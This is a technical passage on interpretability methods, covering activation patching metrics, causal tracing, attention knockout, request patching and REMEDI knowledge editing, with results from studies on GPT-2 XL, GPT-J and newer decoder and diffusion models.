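Raw logit differences are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers often express a patch's effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the share of the gap that patching restored is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A share of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and a share of 1 means it closed the whole gap. The share can fall outside this range. For instance, it exceeds 1 if the patched model favours the correct answer more strongly than the clean one does.

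When the gap is small, the share becomes unstable. Suppose a second prompt has a clean logit difference of 0.1, a corrupted one of 0 and a patched one of 0.5. Its share is 5, and the average over the two prompts is 2.9. Dividing the summed changes by the summed gaps instead gives 3.5/4.1, or 0.85, which describes the pair much better.

Recent studies handle the problem in different ways. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) filters out prompt pairs with small gaps, leaving 229 of 256 pairs in one task. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) mainly reports how often the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports absolute logit differences for a control in which the clean and corrupted runs are nearly identical. Filtering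 is the simplest approach, but it limits the conclusion to prompts on which the corruption had a clear effect.

Even a stable share measures the effect on only one prediction. The share would still be 1 if a patch at "author" restored the verb completely but disturbed the prediction after every word in between.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

An edit can reach the same prediction by several routes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take definitions from causal inference to tell them apart. Let $z$ be the unedited state and $z'$ the edited one. Let $m$ be the values that all intermediate states take in the unedited run, and $m'$ the values they take after the edit. For an output $Y$, such as a logit difference,

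$$\text{total} = Y(z', m') - Y(z, m)$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m)$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(z, m') - Y(z, m)$$

An ordinary edited run measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter makes the edit but freezes everything else at its unedited value. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter restores the edited state to its unedited value but keeps the intermediate states at the values the edit gave them.

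Under these definitions, all spillover is indirect, because at least one attention head has to carry an edit at "author" to the prediction at "admire". Experimenters can divide this indirect effect further by letting $m$ stand for the states at certain positions only. If they edit "author" and freeze "that", "the" and "teachers" at their unedited states in all later layers, any change that remains at "admire" must have come directly from "author". In the opposite run, "author" stays unedited and the three words between receive their states from the edited run, so the change at "admire" comes through them. In the three-token example from the previous section, freezing the second token would remove the path that contributes 0.12 and leave 0.70 of the total 0.82. Attention knockout serves a similar purpose by blocking attention between chosen positions.

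The effects along the two routes may not add up to the total effect. Suppose "admire" can receive the subject's number both from "author" and from a copy at "that". The logit difference between "is" and "are" is 3 without the edit and −1 with it. The table gives this difference when the edit acts through one route, the other or both, for three ways the model might combine the copies.

| How the model uses the two copies | Neither route | From "author" only | Through "that" only | Both routes |
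|---|---|---|---|---|
| one singular copy is enough for "is" | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| "is" requires both copies | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| the copies add up | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If one copy is enough, corrupting either route alone appears to have no effect, although corrupting both lowers the logit difference by 4. If the model needs both copies, each route alone seems responsible for the entire drop. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first case an OR gate and the second an AND gate. Copying corrupted states into a clean run finds every part of an AND gate but can miss parts of an OR gate. Copying clean states into a corrupted run does the reverse.

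Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test for such interactions. They take the value with both routes edited, subtract the two values with one route edited, and add the value with neither edited. The result is −4, 4 and 0 for the three rows. They applied the test to pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. One head copies the remaining name to the output, and an earlier head reduces the copying head's attention to the repeated name. In a typical run, the root-mean-square interaction across the tested states was 2.6 percent of the copying head's usual effect, though the largest value within a run was typically 17 percent. The two heads' outputs combined almost additively, but the experiment fixed the copying head's output at set values, which blocked the known route by which the earlier head influences it.

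An experimenter can also freeze attention weights instead of positions, which separates effects through keys and queries from effects through values. When *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) froze the weights, patching whole states kept 0.90 of its effect, so those patches acted mostly by changing the content that heads carried and only slightly by changing where heads attended. That fraction may not hold for subspace edits, because the same study found that edits along learned directions could have unwanted effects that ran largely through the attention weights.

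A state can be important even if editing it has a small total effect. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and recorded how later layers responded, using 1,209 factual prompts. Other attention layers contributed more, and late feed-forward layers suppressed the top answer less. This response was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the loss in the answer's logit. An edit that directly lowers a logit by 1 may therefore lower it by only 0.3 in total.

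### Value Zeroing

The measures so far record the result of one particular edit. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced Value Zeroing to measure how much each position depends on every other one within a layer. To measure how much position $i$ depends on position $j$, they set the value vector of $j$ to zero in all heads when computing the new state at $i$. The rest of the layer runs as usual, including the feed-forward part. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal state after the layer and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ the state without $j$'s value, the score is

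$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \frac{\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} \cdot \tilde{x}_i}{\lVert \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} \rVert\,\lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert}$$

Calculating the cosine distance between every pair of positions gives a square table for each layer. Euclidean distance and a distance based on rank correlation produced the same pattern.

The method leaves keys and queries intact because changing them would alter the attention weights. Removing the whole token from the layer's input would change the weights on the other tokens, so the score would mix the loss of $j$'s content with this redistribution. Value Zeroing therefore measures only spillover through values. A real edit to a state usually changes its key as well, so its spillover may differ from these scores.

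The main test used 4,276 sentences with grammatical agreement, half for additional training and half for evaluation. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the model has to choose between "do" and "does", and only the cue word, "pictures", determines the answer. The researchers measured the share of each method's total score that fell on the cue when BERT computed the state at the masked word, and how highly the method ranked the cue among the other words. Value Zeroing located cues better than the other methods across the layers. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. An obvious explanation is that attention sinks take up much of the weight.

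That test assumes a model that answers correctly must be using the cue. The assumption is reasonable, since BERT chose the right word 96 percent of the time before the additional training and 99 percent after it, but the cue's information could also reach the hidden word through other positions. Two further tests do not rely on cue location alone. In the first, Mohebbi and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could read singular or plural from the hidden word's state in each layer. Number tended to be easier to read in layers where Value Zeroing gave the cue a high score, with a rank correlation of 0.65, against 0.10 for raw attention. These correlations are imprecise because BERT has only 12 layers.

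The other test blanked out each input word and recorded the drop in the correct answer's probability. Value Zeroing scores, combined across layers, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with these drops, or 0.31 after the additional training. Raw attention's correlations were −0.10 and −0.07. Value Zeroing did best of all the methods, but a correlation of about 0.3 is modest, so its scores can't replace making an edit to find out what it does. The experiments also cover only encoders.

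### How the method changes the answer

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested how much three common choices affect the conclusions of patching experiments. All its experiments copied clean activations into a corrupted run. The factual recall experiments used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and patched the outputs of feed-forward layers.

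Researchers compared two ways of producing the corrupted run. One adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, as in causal tracing, a method for locating facts. The other replaces the subject with a similar one. The effect of patching the subject's last token had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly disappeared with replacement. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

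Noise may exaggerate such peaks because it disturbs more than the fact in question. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy names put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in clean sentences. With noise on the repeated name, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the earlier heads that guide the copying, the restored share was 1.04 after replacement but 0.49 after noise. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, however, replacement produced sharper peaks than noise.

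Their comparison of probability and logit difference is directly relevant to locality. They summed the patching effects over all layers, then divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens.

| How the subject was corrupted | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| replaced by another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| noise added | 1.74 | 0.77 |

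With replacement, patching the last subject token has over four times the effect of patching the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but nearly the same effect when measured by logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens have the larger effect by logit difference. A claim that a fact is located at one token therefore depends partly on the metric.

Measuring probability can also miss parts of the model that suppress the correct answer. In the name task, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. One head known to suppress the correct name scored −0.022, too close to the average head's score to stand out. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and it detected the head.

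The researchers also patched windows of three, five and ten neighbouring layers at once. At its peak, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone, respectively. The layers may work together, or patching the whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering, as with the bands of layers in the previous section.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, measuring logit differences instead of probabilities, and trying single layers before windows of layers. They also suggest corrupting different tokens in turn. When they corrupted the repeated name, they missed most of the three heads that copy names, but when they corrupted the names' earlier occurrences, they found all three with almost every method. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters.

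### What later work adds

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports these recommendations. *Whose Effect Is It?*, from late 2026, still describes the logit difference and the restored share as standard. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* repeated the comparison between noise and replacement, using neutral words as the replacement. The two methods agreed in late layers but diverged in early ones, where noise disrupted the inputs to attention heads that combine information from several tokens. The study's main conclusions held under both methods. Noise is therefore riskiest for claims about early layers.

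Replacing tokens keeps the input natural, but it doesn't guarantee natural states after the patch. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that many kinds of intervention push states away from those the model normally produces. This can activate otherwise dormant pathways, a problem best known from subspace edits. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), other recent research found that patching estimates also contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. The size of a patch is therefore worth reporting along with its effect.

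Patching one component at a time may miss interactions between components. Kadu and colleagues examined pairs of attention layers in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Using only the recorded activations, they derived a hypothetical interaction between the two layers that single patches would have trouble detecting. In 171 runs, patching both layers at once would have made this interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square. The study reanalyzed existing data and reduced each layer's output to one number. It doesn't show that the models contain such interactions, but it does show that single patches may be a poor way to look for them. The researchers recommend recording the patched states as well as the outputs, and running joint patches whenever a claim depends on how two effects combine.

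### Controls

Any large enough edit will change something, so a study has to show that its chosen edit does more than an arbitrary one. The basic control is a random vector of equal length, applied at the same position and layer. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* uses both a random vector and, for subspace edits, a random subspace perpendicular to the learned one, scaled to make both edits the same size. One random direction isn't enough. Kadu and colleagues drew 200 for each run, and the top 5 percent often exceeded ratios of 7 to 11, so their threshold of ten would have meant little without that comparison.

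Random vectors are unlike anything the model normally computes, so patching also needs controls that use real states from unrelated inputs. If a state from "authors" turns "is" into "are", one from "pilot" should not change the verb. If it does, the model may be responding to the mismatch rather than to grammatical number. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* used this kind of control to study a phrase that makes a model change language. States from the real phrase moved the logit difference, while states from a scrambled version had no effect in any layer. Using several sources is better than using one because the results of individual patches vary widely, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each prompt.

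One test of locality compares three edits: at "author" only, at every other position, and at all positions. If the edit at "author" alone changes the verb as much as the edit at all positions, the state at "author" was sufficient to produce that change at that layer. If the edit at "author" fails but the edit at all positions succeeds, other positions probably hold copies of the information. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* makes a similar comparison at each layer, patching the positions that hold corrupted tokens separately from the rest.

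An edit at six positions needs its own random control because it may succeed merely by being larger than an edit at one position. If the vectors added at each position have equal length, the total change is about 2.4 times as long, because total length grows with the square root of the number of positions. Adding random vectors of the same length at the same six positions shows how much of the effect comes from size alone.

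## At which tokens does a model hold a fact while recalling it?

A language model that has learned where the Space Needle is continues the text "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Researchers divide such a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (its location) and an object (Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object from what it learned in training. Experimenters ask which token positions have states that determine the answer, and after which layers.

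### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find these states. It takes three runs.

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save every state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
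3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one state with its value from the first run. Let the later layers run normally and see how far the probability recovers.

The third run gives the effect of a single state:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}$$

A full trace restores every state in turn. For a six-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, that means restoring 288 states.

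Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the average probability of the answer was 27.0 percent without noise and 8.5 percent with it. Restoring a single state had a strong effect at two sites. The first, which was the new finding, was the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers. The effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring one state recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0 percent, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.) The second site was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, where an effect is unavoidable because the model computes its prediction from that token's final state.

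Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the best group of layers, centred on layer 32, raised the probability to 16.5 percent.

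A restored state at "Needle" could help by identifying the building, while later layers retrieve the city. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored a state but kept the feed-forward outputs at that position at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with attention outputs did not produce this contrast. A low-layer state therefore seems to identify the subject, and the feed-forward layers after it add something the model needs to answer. The researchers proposed that these layers recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the last token.

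The early peak remained when the researchers changed the type of noise or also corrupted the token after the subject. Zhang and Nanda showed that it is much less robust to replacing the subject instead of adding noise.

### Names that break the pattern

The last subject token is the strongest early position on average, but not for every fact. When the model recalled Microsoft from "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and some of the information apparently passed through attention at "Media". For the Tokyo headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" was decisive, and restoring "Electric" slightly lowered the probability of the right answer. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the important token was "Madame". In all three names, an early word narrows down the answer. Meng and colleagues also show a case in which no part of the subject's name was decisive.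 The model predicted that a musician played the piano, apparently because the prompt contained "performing".

The best layer also varies between prompts. When the researchers chose the most effective layer at the last subject token for each prompt, the average restored probability was 19.5 percent, higher than at any fixed layer. This figure somewhat overstates the variation, because choosing the maximum favours measurements that are high by chance.

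Traces of GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, showed the same two sites. At the last subject token, attention in the first few layers mattered more than it did in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-NeoX, restoring a state at a token before the last subject token reduced the probability of the answer, which is further evidence that partial names can mislead a model.

### Attention knockout

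Causal tracing finds states that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show when or by what route their content reaches the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this with attention knockout, which stops position $i$ from attending to position $j$ in chosen layers. They set the attention score to minus infinity in every head, which makes the attention weight zero. The state at $j$ stays intact, and other positions can still attend to it.

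"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". The experiment blocked the last position from attending to either the subject tokens or the other tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, in earlier layers. The last position thus received information about the relation before information about the subject, even in prompts that mention the subject first.

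In GPT-2 XL, the last subject token again stood out. The prediction usually stayed the same when this was the only subject token that the last position could attend to. When the last position could attend to another subject token but not this one, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent.

Part of the 60 percent drop may have little to do with the subject. Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt usually hurt the prediction, whatever the token was, probably because the first token is often an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues didn't block the first token, blocking the other subject tokens lowered the probability by up to 40 percent instead of 60. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. But in prompts that begin with the subject, leaving the first token unblocked also lets some information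 about the subject through, so the comparison doesn't measure the sink effect exactly.

Knockout can also miss information that other positions picked up in earlier layers and passed on. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and block several layers at once to reduce it. A large drop is good evidence that a direct connection matters, but the answer may still depend on the blocked token when the drop is small.

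### Three steps of recall

Geva and colleagues combined these results into an account with three steps.

1. In the early and middle layers, the state at the last subject token gains many attributes of the subject.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last position.
3. In the upper layers, the last position attends to the subject, and attention heads extract the attribute that fits the relation.

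To test the first step, they applied the logit lens to intermediate states and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. After layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, for example, the state for "Iron Man" gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Zeroing the outputs of ten early feed-forward layers at that position reduced the share by about 88 percent. Doing the same with attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

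In the third step, the attention output at the last position gave the eventual answer the highest score of all tokens in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of the prompts. The figure fell to 30.2 percent when the last position couldn't attend to the subject, and to 31.5 percent when it couldn't attend to the other tokens. The feed-forward output at the last position did the same for only 31.3 percent of the prompts.

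In the cases where attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens scored from the subject's state, so extraction did more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment. When later attention layers were given the subject's states from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Early states from the other positions reduced the rate less, so the information about the relation was ready in earlier layers.

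The attention heads supplied some of the association between subject and answer. In 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head had weights that linked a token in the subject's name to the answer. One head, for example, linked "iPod" to "Apple". The state at the subject may then only need to identify the product, and the head can produce the company. Showing that a subject's state is necessary for an answer therefore doesn't show that the state contains the answer.

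These measurements rely on the logit lens, which only approximates a state's content, especially in early layers. The account also describes averages, and for almost a third of the prompts, the answer did not rank first at any attention layer.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model remembered the fact. A model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where Lindgren was born or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 prompts used in much of the earlier work on GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 probably allowed such a shortcut and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized.

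The researchers built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The exact-recall set contained prompts about well-known subjects that the model answered correctly and consistently, with no shortcut the researchers could detect. The heuristics set used invented names, so the model couldn't have learned the facts, and included only prompts where the model's confident answer matched a cue in the name or the wording. The guesswork set contained prompts whose answers changed when the question was rephrased. A fourth set, taken from Wikipedia sentences, required ordinary text prediction but no recall of a fact.

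The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The percentages are the approximate largest falls in the prediction's probability under attention knockout.

| Type of prompt | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked | Main site in causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact recall | 80% | 15% | last subject token, middle layers |
| heuristics | no clear fall | 20% | no single decisive position |
| guesswork | 40% | 50% | last prompt token, late layers |
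| ordinary text | 7% | 50% | last prompt token, late layers |

Only exact recall produced the clear middle-layer peak in feed-forward outputs at the last subject token. A roughly equal mixture of the three kinds of factual prompt produced the same peak, although two-thirds of those prompts lacked it when studied separately. An average trace can therefore suggest a mechanism that only a minority of the prompts share. Saynova and colleagues don't claim that this explains all the earlier results, but their separate traces strengthen the case that the early site is involved in exact recall, while making it less likely that the site is involved in every correct answer.

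The traces also differed enough for a small classifier to identify the type of prompt. Given the effects at the first and last subject tokens and the last prompt token, it was 72 to 78 percent accurate, against 25 percent for guessing. Some of this difference may come from how the sets were made, since the heuristics set used invented names and the exact-recall set used real ones. The 1,322 prompts in the exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL also covered only 191 facts. The researchers acknowledge that their filters miss some shortcuts and that results within a set varied with the probability of the prediction.

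### The relation and the last position

In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation mainly selects an attribute from the subject's state. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the relation a larger role in *Relation Also Knows*. They repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", for example, they corrupted "is a citizen of" and left the name intact.

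Restoring feed-forward or attention outputs had the largest effect at the last relation token. Averaged over layers, the effect there was 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, while no other position exceeded 0.06. In Llama 2 7B, it was 0.06 points at the last relation token and at most 0.02 elsewhere. The last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, so part of this result is unsurprising.

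For each relation, Liu and colleagues collected 200 possible attributes and counted how many were among the 50 highest-scoring tokens for the last position's state. In GPT-2 XL, this number rose until about layer 36 and then levelled off. Feed-forward layers at the last position contributed much more to the rise than attention did. For a question about citizenship, the last position may thus accumulate plausible answers of the right type while the subject's state accumulates facts about the person. This is compatible with the extraction step, but knowledge of the relation may also narrow down the possible answers at the last position.

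*Relation Before Entity* (2026) also found that, at the final token, information about the relation begins to control the model's answer before information about the entity does. With the threshold for control set at 0.4, the gap was 10 to 16 tested layers, or 31 to 44 percent of the model's depth. The relation came first in all 16 combinations of model and threshold, with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. Information about the entity was available at its own token from the earliest layers, so the delay was in its effect on the final token.

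### Request patching

If the last position contains the question before it contains the answer, patching it at the right layer should change only the question. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) tested this by patching the last position's state between prompts with different stories and questions. For example, the first prompt asks for the city in its story, which is Valencia, and the second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The patch copies the last position's state from the first prompt into a run on the second. In Pythia-2.8b, the result depended on the layer patched.

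| Layer of the patch | Answer in this example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| before 13 | Bob | the patch has no effect on the answer |
| 15 or 16 | Paris | the first question is applied to the second story |
| after 27 | Valencia | the patch carries the first prompt's answer |

The researchers call the middle case request patching. At layers 15 and 16, the patched model answered the transferred question as accurately as it normally answered questions of this kind. The switch was sudden, but the model had probably processed the question over several layers at earlier positions before attention moved the result to the last position. The patch also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the state carried more than the question's exact wording or position.

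Variengien and Winsor repeated the test on 15 tasks and 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, request patching kept at least 70 percent of the normal probability of a correct answer. The main exception was an abstract pattern-copying task in large models. In most of the tasks, as in the stories, the answer was in the prompt. Only one of the six task types required recalling facts from memory, such as the continent where Muhammad Ali lived. The result is therefore strong evidence for how models handle questions at the last position, but weaker evidence for how they retrieve stored facts.

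The clean division by layer didn't extend to individual attention heads. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads retrieved the city from the story only when the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. After patching, the later components still worked much as they did on an ordinary prompt combining the same story and question, with a relative difference of less than 12 percent.

A patch of this kind can also counteract misleading instructions. The researchers added such instructions to prompts that asked for a story's city, which reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5 percent. Patching in the last position's state from one trusted prompt raised accuracy to 97.5 percent. The side effect on prompts without misleading text was small, with accuracy falling from 100 to 98 percent, although the test used a single simple question.

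### Newer decoders

The position of the early site has held up better than the claim that feed-forward layers dominate it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts for each model. It focused on the last subject token, where restoring early-layer outputs had strong effects in all four families. In most GPT and Llama models, the important outputs were those of the feed-forward layers. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention was also important, and it had the larger effect in several of them.

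Their tests gave conflicting results on how much this attention mattered. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they restored a state but kept the outputs of the most important attention layers at their noisy values, which reduced the effect of restoring it by only 8 percent. Doing the same with feed-forward layers reduced the effect by 84 percent. When they instead set the attention outputs to zero over five neighbouring early layers, the model produced far fewer tokens related to the subject.

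Choe and colleagues trust the second test more and conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. But early attention at the last subject token brings in the earlier parts of the name, so removing it may leave the model unable to identify the subject. That would prevent recall even if the fact came from the feed-forward layers.

### Masked diffusion models

All the models so far are decoders, in which the last subject token is the only subject token that can attend to the whole name. This could explain why the early site is at that token. Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, can be used to test this explanation because every position can attend to both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, with two decoders of similar size,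 Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They placed eight mask tokens after each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one.

In all four models, early and middle feed-forward layers had their main effect at the last subject token, and attention in the upper layers had its main effect at the answer position. Of the two diffusion models, LLaDA provides the more informative result because it was trained from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and may have inherited the pattern. Causal attention can't be the whole reason for the effect at the last subject token, since LLaDA never used it.

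The early site was weaker in the diffusion models. The gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities, so lower certainty in the diffusion models does not seem to explain it. For facts with a probability of at least 0.9, restoration at the last subject token recovered up to 49 percent of the lost probability in LLaDA, compared with 86 percent in Llama 3, and up to 67 percent in Dream, compared with 93 percent in Qwen2.5. Recall in the diffusion models therefore seems to depend less on any single position.

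In three more diffusion models, the main feed-forward effect was again inside the subject's name in early layers, but the exact token was less consistent. In DiffuGPT-m (355 million parameters), the effect peaked at the first subject token, whereas in the decoder it was built from, the effect peaked at the last.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced how information reaches the answer position by restoring states either across the subject's tokens or at the mask token. Through layers 1 to 24, restoring the subject's states gave a score between 0.7 and 0.9, while restoring the mask's state had almost no effect. This pattern reversed between about layers 25 and 28, and by the end restoring the mask's state alone fully recovered the answer. High scores at the subject are expected in the first layers, where restoring every noisy token nearly undoes the corruption.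 The high scores that continue to layer 24 are more informative, because they mean the answer position still depended on the subject's states that late in the model.

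## Can a fact be changed at the name alone, and what else changes?

If the last token of a name is an important site of recall, changing the state there might be enough to change a fact. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, tested this with REMEDI, which adds a learned vector to that state at one layer and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

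### How REMEDI works

Suppose the aim is to make GPT-J, a model from 2021, describe the footballer Megan Rapinoe as a tennis player. REMEDI first runs GPT-J on a sentence that states the new fact, "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of tennis", and averages the states for the words after the name. A matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ convert this average, $h_{\text{attr}}$, into an edit to the name's state:

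$$z = h_{\text{name}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

The researchers then give GPT-J a prompt about Rapinoe that doesn't mention tennis, and overwrite the state at the last token of her name with $z$. The same $W$ and $b$ serve for every fact. They come from training on 5,000 example facts, during which GPT-J's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_z(\text{new}) + \lambda_1 \ln p_z(\text{old}) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{z,i} \,\|\, p_i\right)$$

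where $p_z$ stands for the edited model's probabilities, $p_{z,i}$ and $p_i$ are the edited and unedited predictions at position $i$, and the weights are $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$. The term for the new answer raises the probability of "tennis". The term for the old answer lowers the probability of "soccer", which may otherwise stay high because GPT-J learned it in training.

The KL term limits spillover. In the prompt "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", the prediction after "of" has to change, but the predictions after "plays", "the" and "sport" should stay the same. The term adds up the KL divergence of the edited model's predictions from the unedited model's at these three positions. Without it, training could produce a vector that makes the model predict "tennis" after every word. Taken in this direction, the divergence becomes large when the edited model gives high probability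 to a word to which the unedited model gave almost none.

This penalty covers only the sentence used in training, not answers to other questions about Rapinoe, such as where she was born, so nothing in the sum directly protects her other attributes. The penalty also doesn't always prevent repetition. After an edit that made the footballer Viktor Klonaridis a quarterback, GPT-J described his greatest strength as "quarterback quarterback quarterback quarterback".

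### Results on CounterFact

Hernandez and colleagues tested REMEDI on another 5,000 examples from CounterFact, a collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. They edited layer 1 because early layers worked better than later ones for overwriting known facts. The table compares REMEDI with two changes to the prompt and two changes to the weights.

| Method | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Essence |
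|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| Name replaced by another that fits the new fact | 79.9 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 100.0 | 10.6 | 28.6 |
| ROME, an edit to one weight matrix | 100.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 |

Efficacy is the percentage of facts for which the new answer becomes more probable than the old one on a prompt worded differently from the statement of the fact. By this measure, an edit at the name alone almost always works, and it works more often than telling the model the fact. But the measure is lenient, because the two answers may both be improbable.

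In a second experiment, GPT-J had to pick a person's occupation from 28 options. The people had first names such as "Anita", and the model had no stored facts about them. With only the name in the prompt, it was right 5 percent of the time. When REMEDI put the content of a biographical sentence into the name's state at layer 12, accuracy rose to 66 percent, so editing one state can supply a fact that appears nowhere else in the input. With the biographical sentence in the prompt, accuracy was 55 percent without the edit and 71 percent with it.

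REMEDI's advantage over prompting is partly due to GPT-J being poor at using its input. In Llama 2 13B, accuracy was already 71 percent with the biography in the prompt, and REMEDI raised it only to 72. Hernandez and colleagues add that most of their example prompts already worked in GPT-4.

### Neighbourhood and essence

Neighbourhood measures how often predictions about similar but distinct things stay the same. Suppose an edit moves London Bridge to Arizona, and a test prompt is about Tower Bridge. The name "London Bridge" doesn't occur in that prompt, so there is no state to edit and the run is identical to an unedited one. The score of 100 therefore follows almost entirely from how researchers apply the edit. Both changes to the prompt also score 100, for the same reason. ROME scores lower because the model uses the altered matrix to process every text.

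A prompt that mentions both bridges would be a harder test. If "London Bridge" comes first, attention can carry part of the edit to the state for "Tower Bridge", and the model might then locate both bridges in Arizona.

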